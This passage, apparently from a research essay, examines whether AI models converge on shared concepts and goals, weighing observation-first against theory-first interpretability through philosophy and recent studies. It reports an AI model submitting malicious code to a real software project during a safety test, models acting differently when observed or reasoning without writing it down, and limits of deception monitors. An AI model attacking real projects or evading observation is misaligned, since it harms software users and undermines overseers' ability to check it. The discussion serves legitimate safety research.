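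For work assignments, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and for some pairs of models it was close to zero. These rankings covered just nine sectors of the economy, so a single pair of models would need a correlation of about 0.7 to stand out from chance. Weak models tended to agree with each other, as did strong models. It looks more as if preferences about work change as models improve, since we'd expect weak models to agree least with one another if they just had noisier versions of the same preferences. In either case the comparison is between choices, and two models could make the same choices for different reasons.

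### Shared dynamics without a shared goal

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next if an agent takes a given action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models converge, using five simulated tasks, including crossing a maze and manipulating a rope. Each world model had a frozen image network that turned pictures into vectors, and a predictor that learned to forecast the next vectors from the current ones and the action. The researchers varied the image network between models but kept the predictor's design the same.

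The researchers used mKNN to compare each predictor with the best-performing one, which was built on DINOv2. Predictors based on two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to it during training in most of the tasks. The researchers also checked that the predictors weren't just passing on similarities between the image networks. Similarity was usually lower between the barely trained predictors than between the image networks, and then often rose with training. It did not keep rising steadily with longer training.

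A predictor based on ResNet, an older kind of network, stayed different from the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but it was also the worst planner on four of the five tasks, and under the Platonic hypothesis, weak models should be less alike. With only one ResNet in the comparison, we can't separate the effect of architecture from that of weak performance.

They also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trainable networks in between. In the simple maze, the stitched models reached their target 72 to 90 per cent of the time. In a harder task with a wall, DINOv2 followed by SigLIP succeeded 62 per cent of the time, while the two combinations that began with MAE almost never did. The connecting networks therefore couldn't make every pair work, so the successes are reasonable evidence that some predictors represent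 motion in compatible ways.

None of this required the world models to have a goal. To make a plan, a separate program tries out sequences of actions in the world model and looks for the one that minimises

C = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

where ẑ is the predicted final state and z_goal is the vector for a picture of the desired result. The researchers supply the picture. If they supply a different one, the same world model will help to bring about a different result, and if the program maximised C instead, it would help to avoid the original one.

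### How much evidence is there across models?

Researchers studying how models represent objects have compared hundreds of pairs of models on the same photographs and captions, matched thousands of features, and used one model's vectors to make another write about cats or London. No comparable work exists for goals. Mini and colleagues' maze agent and the preference vector in Gemma are the clearest cases in which editing a goal-like representation changed behaviour, but neither experiment moved that representation into a separately trained model. The large comparisons between models, by Mazeika and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, mostly compare the models' choices. The assistant axis is a good match between models' internal representations, but it describes which character a model is playing rather than its goals. Other researchers have planted objectives in models to see whether investigators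 can find them, which tests the investigators' methods but not whether goals converge.

The gap seems to come mainly from a lack of testing. The existing negative results, such as the failure of steering in Qwen and the mismatch between misalignment directions, come from comparisons within one model or between versions of it. They suggest that goals may vary with training, but they don't measure how much separately trained models differ.

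Goals are also harder to compare than concepts. A researcher can compare two models' representations of a dog by showing both models the same dog. Comparing their goals requires situations in which different goals would lead to different actions, and the researcher has to be sure that both models understand the situation and can act on it. Current chatbots make poor subjects because they all have much the same job, which could by itself explain any agreement between them.

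Small agents would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train several Craftax agents from different random weights, rewarding half for killing cows and half for gathering coal, while giving them all enough experience of both. They could then test whether a probe that detects cows and an edit that makes an agent hunt them still work when transferred between agents. If the probe worked in every agent but the edit worked only in those with the same reward, that would be direct evidence that agents can share concepts of objects without sharing the mechanisms behind their goals. If the edit worked in all of them, the case for reading goals by observation would be much stronger than it is now.

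## What convergence implies about observation-first and theory-first methods

Researchers have rarely compared goals across separately trained models, so the convergence evidence that bears on the choice of method is mainly about concepts of objects. An observation-first researcher can use agreement between models to check what one model seems to contain, but a theory-first researcher can reply that two models might agree about every object and still pursue different goals.

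### Agreement as a check on the observer

Someone who observes without a theory may be looking at an accident of one model or one tool. Natural scientists have the same problem with instruments and have sometimes dealt with it before they had a theory. Hasok Chang describes an example in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In the 1840s physicists had no settled theory of temperature, so Victor Regnault couldn't check a thermometer against the true temperature. He tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass drifted apart at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed together, so he relied on air.

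Finding the same feature in several separately trained models is evidence that the feature is real. Suppose that 80 per cent of the features a model really uses reappear in another model, and that 20 per cent of spurious ones do. One reappearance then multiplies the odds that a feature is real by four, and three independent reappearances multiply them by 64.

However, the checks have to be independent, and most studies of convergence apply one tool to many models. This guards against accidents of a particular model but not against a bias in the tool. Regnault's test had the same weakness, since a whole set of thermometers can give the same wrong reading. Combining different tools is a better check on the observer, and the transferred steering vectors for German and for dogs pass this stricter test.

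Useful categories have also come before the theories that explained them. Linnaeus classified species about a century before Darwin explained why they fall into groups within groups, and Darwin used those groups as evidence for common descent. But Linnaeus also sorted minerals into classes and orders, and that scheme didn't last. Linnaeus couldn't tell from his method which of the two classifications would reflect something deeper. Researchers who classify features are in much the same position, and their success with objects is only weak evidence that the same approach will work for goals.

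### What shared concepts leave out

Theory-first researchers can also object that a probe already contains a theory, because researchers choose what to look for. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses probes for truth. Researchers train these probes on statements labelled true or false and take success as a sign that the model represents truth, but almost the same labels would fit "widely believed by experts", so success doesn't show which property the probe has found.

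Friedman and Duede recount an early case that went wrong. Azaria and Mitchell trained a truth classifier on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that reverses when the statement contains a negation. Suppose the two are equally strong and a probe simply adds them:

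| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe is perfect on affirmative statements but useless on negated ones. Convergence wouldn't expose this mistake, because if every model had both directions, the probe could transfer between models and fail the same way in each.

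A stronger argument for theory comes from convergence itself. The more similar capable models' concepts are, the less we can learn about a particular model's goals by listing its concepts. A trustworthy model and a treacherous one would both have a concept of deception, because both need it to predict what people do. They would differ in how they use it, and to recognise that difference we need some idea of what distinguishes planning to deceive from predicting that someone else will.

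An observation-first researcher could reply that shared concepts make the differences between models easier to see. This idea is promising but hard to carry out with today's tools. Sparse autoencoders can miss features even in the model they are trained on, so a feature missing from one autoencoder's dictionary is poor evidence of a difference between models. Researchers would also have to decide which real differences matter.

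### What a representation is about

On a strong reading of the Platonic representation hypothesis, models are recovering the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity between models can't support this reading without an account of what gives a representation its content.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised what he called the disjunction problem. Suppose a network produces a certain pattern of activation when it receives a photograph of a dog, and also when it receives one of a horse in fog. We'd like to say that the pattern represents dogs and that the network sometimes makes mistakes, but "dog or horse in fog" fits the causes of the pattern better, and on that reading the network makes no mistake. If two networks both respond this way, their similarity score will be the same whichever reading is correct.

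Ruth Millikan and others answer that content depends on function. On this view, called teleosemantics, a state represents whatever its function is to indicate, and it has that function because of the system's history. For animals, the relevant history is mostly evolution. Donald Davidson tested such theories with the Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy has no history, so its states would seem to represent nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the copy's first moments, but holds that its states can acquire content as it learns from success and failure. On Shea's account, content also depends on how other parts of the system use the state.

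Training gives neural networks a history of this kind. When an image classifier labels a horse in fog as a dog, training adjusts the weights to make that answer less likely, which is a good reason to call it an error. Language models are harder to judge, because their basic training corrects only predictions about text. The function of a direction labelled "dog" may be to indicate dogs, or to indicate passages where words such as "leash" and "bark" are likely, and the two usually occur together in ordinary writing.

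Landau and Keren suggest studying what activations do in particular tasks and which later parts of the network use them. Experiments that transfer a steering vector from one model to another already do a little of this, so they are better evidence about content than similarity scores.

Landau and Keren are less convincing when they present Gröger and colleagues' null calibration as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. Calibration removes only the similarity that would remain if the inputs were paired at random. A shared tendency to mistake foggy horses for dogs isn't random, so it would remain after calibration, and calibration would not settle what the two networks represent.

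### Convergent realism and Laudan's objection

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories come closer to the truth over time. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that had succeeded for a time even though their central terms referred to nothing. Chemists had explained burning with phlogiston, and physicists had explained heat with a fluid called caloric and light with waves in an ether. Most nineteenth-century physicists agreed that the ether existed, and theories based on it made correct predictions, so agreement and predictive success together do not guarantee that a theory's terms refer to anything real.

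Some realists, notably John Worrall, answer that the structure of such theories survives. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects came from an ether theory, and Maxwell's later theory kept them. This reply suits neural networks fairly well, because similarity scores compare only the relations between inputs. But it helps interpretability researchers less than it seems to, because the same relations can fit different concepts. In the imaginary world of dogs, cats, trucks and cars, swapping the animals with the vehicles leaves the table of similarities unchanged. Researchers can tell which rows concern animals only because they know which photographs they used. Something besides structure has to connect the representations to the world, which raises Fodor's problem again.

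Laudan's objection is weaker against interpretability than against realism. A researcher wants to know what a model represents, whether or not the thing exists, just as a historian of chemistry has to understand phlogiston. The objection matters when researchers predict what future systems will represent. A feature that all of today's models share might be like caloric, useful for now but absent from a better model. Something like this may have happened in AlphaZero, where Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to read from the network as it improved.

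Physics also gives some reason to doubt that there is a single set of natural concepts. Boltzmann's entropy counts the microscopic arrangements that look the same on a large scale, so its value depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. Different theories work at different scales and can be hard to connect. Models trained on photographs and text about everyday objects might therefore agree with one another, while a system trained only on the motion of proteins developed concepts that didn't fit well with theirs. But even if different scales and subjects need different concepts, all observers could still arrive at the same ones for each. Temperature applies to both gas and radiation, despite their different makeup, and observers with different kinds of thermometers agree about it.

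The cause of convergence also affects how much it can reassure us about alignment. If models share concepts because companies train them on human data, they may stop sharing them once companies stop using that data. Even if a system kept a concept of human welfare, having the concept wouldn't by itself motivate the system to promote human welfare.

### Beliefs, desires and indeterminacy

Even if we knew exactly what a model represented, we might not know its attitude toward that content. A system could believe that an earthquake has happened, suppose for the sake of argument that one has, or have one as a goal. Chalmers calls such states propositional attitudes and proposes a long-term project of "thought logging", which would keep a running record of an AI system's most important attitudes. The project doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind, since even a thermostat can represent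 the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70.

Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from inactive ones, which it would encode in its weights. Nearly all convergence experiments compare activations, so they could miss a goal that stays inactive on the test inputs.

In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what he believes, desires and means. Interpretability researchers are in nearly that position, since they can inspect every weight. In Davidson's version, the interpreter has only Karl's behaviour. W. V. Quine had already argued that several incompatible interpretations might fit all the evidence, and Davidson developed the point. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies it to thought logging. If more than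 one set of beliefs and desires fits the evidence, there may be no unique log to recover, and what the log contains will depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

Suppose a travel assistant will pay up to £100 extra for a refundable ticket in case of a strike. It might put the chance of a strike at 10 per cent and treat being stranded as a loss of £1,000, or it might put the chance at 50 per cent and the loss at £200. The expected loss is £100 either way, so we can't tell from this choice which interpretation is correct.

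Another experiment can distinguish the two interpretations. If we convince the assistant that the chance of a strike is 20 per cent, it should pay up to £200 on the first interpretation and £40 on the second. But this works only if the assistant believes what we tell it, which is another claim about its beliefs. A probe for the probability of a strike might help, but we'd have to show that the assistant uses the number as a probability and that the number doesn't just reflect how often the conversation mentions strikes.

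Some indeterminacy is harmless. Davidson compared it to recording the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The difference between the two interpretations of the assistant matters more because they predict different behaviour. Convergence doesn't help researchers choose between them, since a second model with the same concepts and choices would fit both equally well. The theory-first side is right that researchers need some assumptions about how beliefs and desires produce action, but they may not need a complete theory of agency. The ticket experiment assumes only that the assistant weighs losses by their probability.

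### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede criticise a common way of looking for attitudes inside language models. Researchers list the features of a belief, such as being generally accurate, fitting with other beliefs and guiding behaviour, then look for an internal state that has them. But other states may have these features too. For example, a lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the setting and check whether the state changes with it.

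Evidence from inside a model can be similarly ambiguous about whether the model has intentions. Williams, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, examined evidence that a language model writing a couplet represents a possible rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. A rhyme that the model doesn't choose can still influence the line, and Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose plans that leave a fallback open.

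They recommend starting with behaviour, and varying the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the model's training. They follow an example from neuroscience. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and saw that prey produce much narrower signals. When researchers imitated those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

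A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute illustrates both the value and the limits of this approach. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test. The model may have thought its target was fictional. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall. This counts against that explanation, unless the model didn't believe what it was told, which internal evidence might settle.

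Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Their argument is therefore a stronger case against relying on internal evidence alone than for always putting behaviour first.

### Must a theory of minds come first?

Researchers who work on the theory of agents often say that "we are confused about agency". In *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, argues with about 65 per cent confidence that the phrase misdescribes what people know. Economics, statistics, game theory and decision theory already describe agents with many of the same concepts. Wyeth compares agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but works through many mechanisms. On this view, researchers should work on particular problems, such as what it means for one system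 to reliably accept correction from another.

A commenter called Richard, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, replied that the problem is the current paradigm, expected utility maximisation, in which an agent chooses the action with the best average outcome. He argued that its anomalies suggest a better paradigm exists, and compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when physicists had working equations for space and time but were missing something fundamental. Wyeth saw no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and compared AI safety to landing on the Moon, an engineering project with a definite goal. Another participant thought the field had advanced about as far as the rocket equation.

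Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, argued in 2023 that to create minds with large effects of our choosing, we must first understand what determines a mind's effects. In the exchange with Wyeth, Benson-Tilsen pointed out that a biologist after Linnaeus might have thought biology was in good order because every species had a place in the classification. Wyeth suspected that the theory of agency is already more complete than biology was in 1800, and added that Lamarck soon supplied a partly correct theory. Wyeth called Lamarck a contemporary of Darwin, but Lamarck published that theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born. *On the Origin of Species* appeared 50 years later, which suggests that a partly correct theory can leave a field confused for a long time.

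The two disagreed less about whether it is enough to understand one particular system. Wyeth argued that it is often easier to design something predictable than to check an arbitrary design. For example, programmers can write programs they can prove correct, although no method can verify every program. Benson-Tilsen accepted that we may not need to understand all minds, but thought we need to understand minds in general somewhat better, because a mind that modifies itself may not keep the parts we have studied.

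Wyeth's argument supports building readable systems more than it supports observing existing ones. Developers train today's models instead of designing their internal workings, so an interpretability researcher is more like someone checking a stranger's program. Convergence would make that work more worthwhile, but it doesn't address the point about self-modification, because the convergence experiments compare models that don't rewrite themselves.

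### How research practice has moved

While this debate continued, two leading interpretability teams changed their priorities for practical reasons. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and where interpretability has an advantage, and they measure their progress empirically. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Investigating this specific question about one model doesn't require a full account of the model's concepts.

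Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Another is that investigating incidents such as the attack on the software project often requires working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

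These changes don't settle the dispute over method. The attempt at complete reverse-engineering was largely observation-first, and its difficulty suggests that observation alone is slow. But both teams now choose narrower questions and test their answers more directly, and neither responded by turning to a theory of agency.

Much of this work can succeed whether the observation-first or the theory-first side is right. To monitor a model for deception, for example, researchers can train a probe on that model and test it on new examples. If the probe works, it doesn't matter whether other models represent deception in the same way, or whether anyone has a good theory of what deception is. If the next model represents deception differently, researchers can train another probe, though convergence would save them some work.

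A monitor is harder to trust on misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. It might catch 95 of 100 known examples but none of a new kind, and researchers can't measure its accuracy on examples they don't have. They need some reason to expect the new misbehaviour to involve the same internal signs as the old. Evidence that those signs recur across many models and kinds of deception would help, as would a theory of what all deception requires, but researchers currently have only a little of either.
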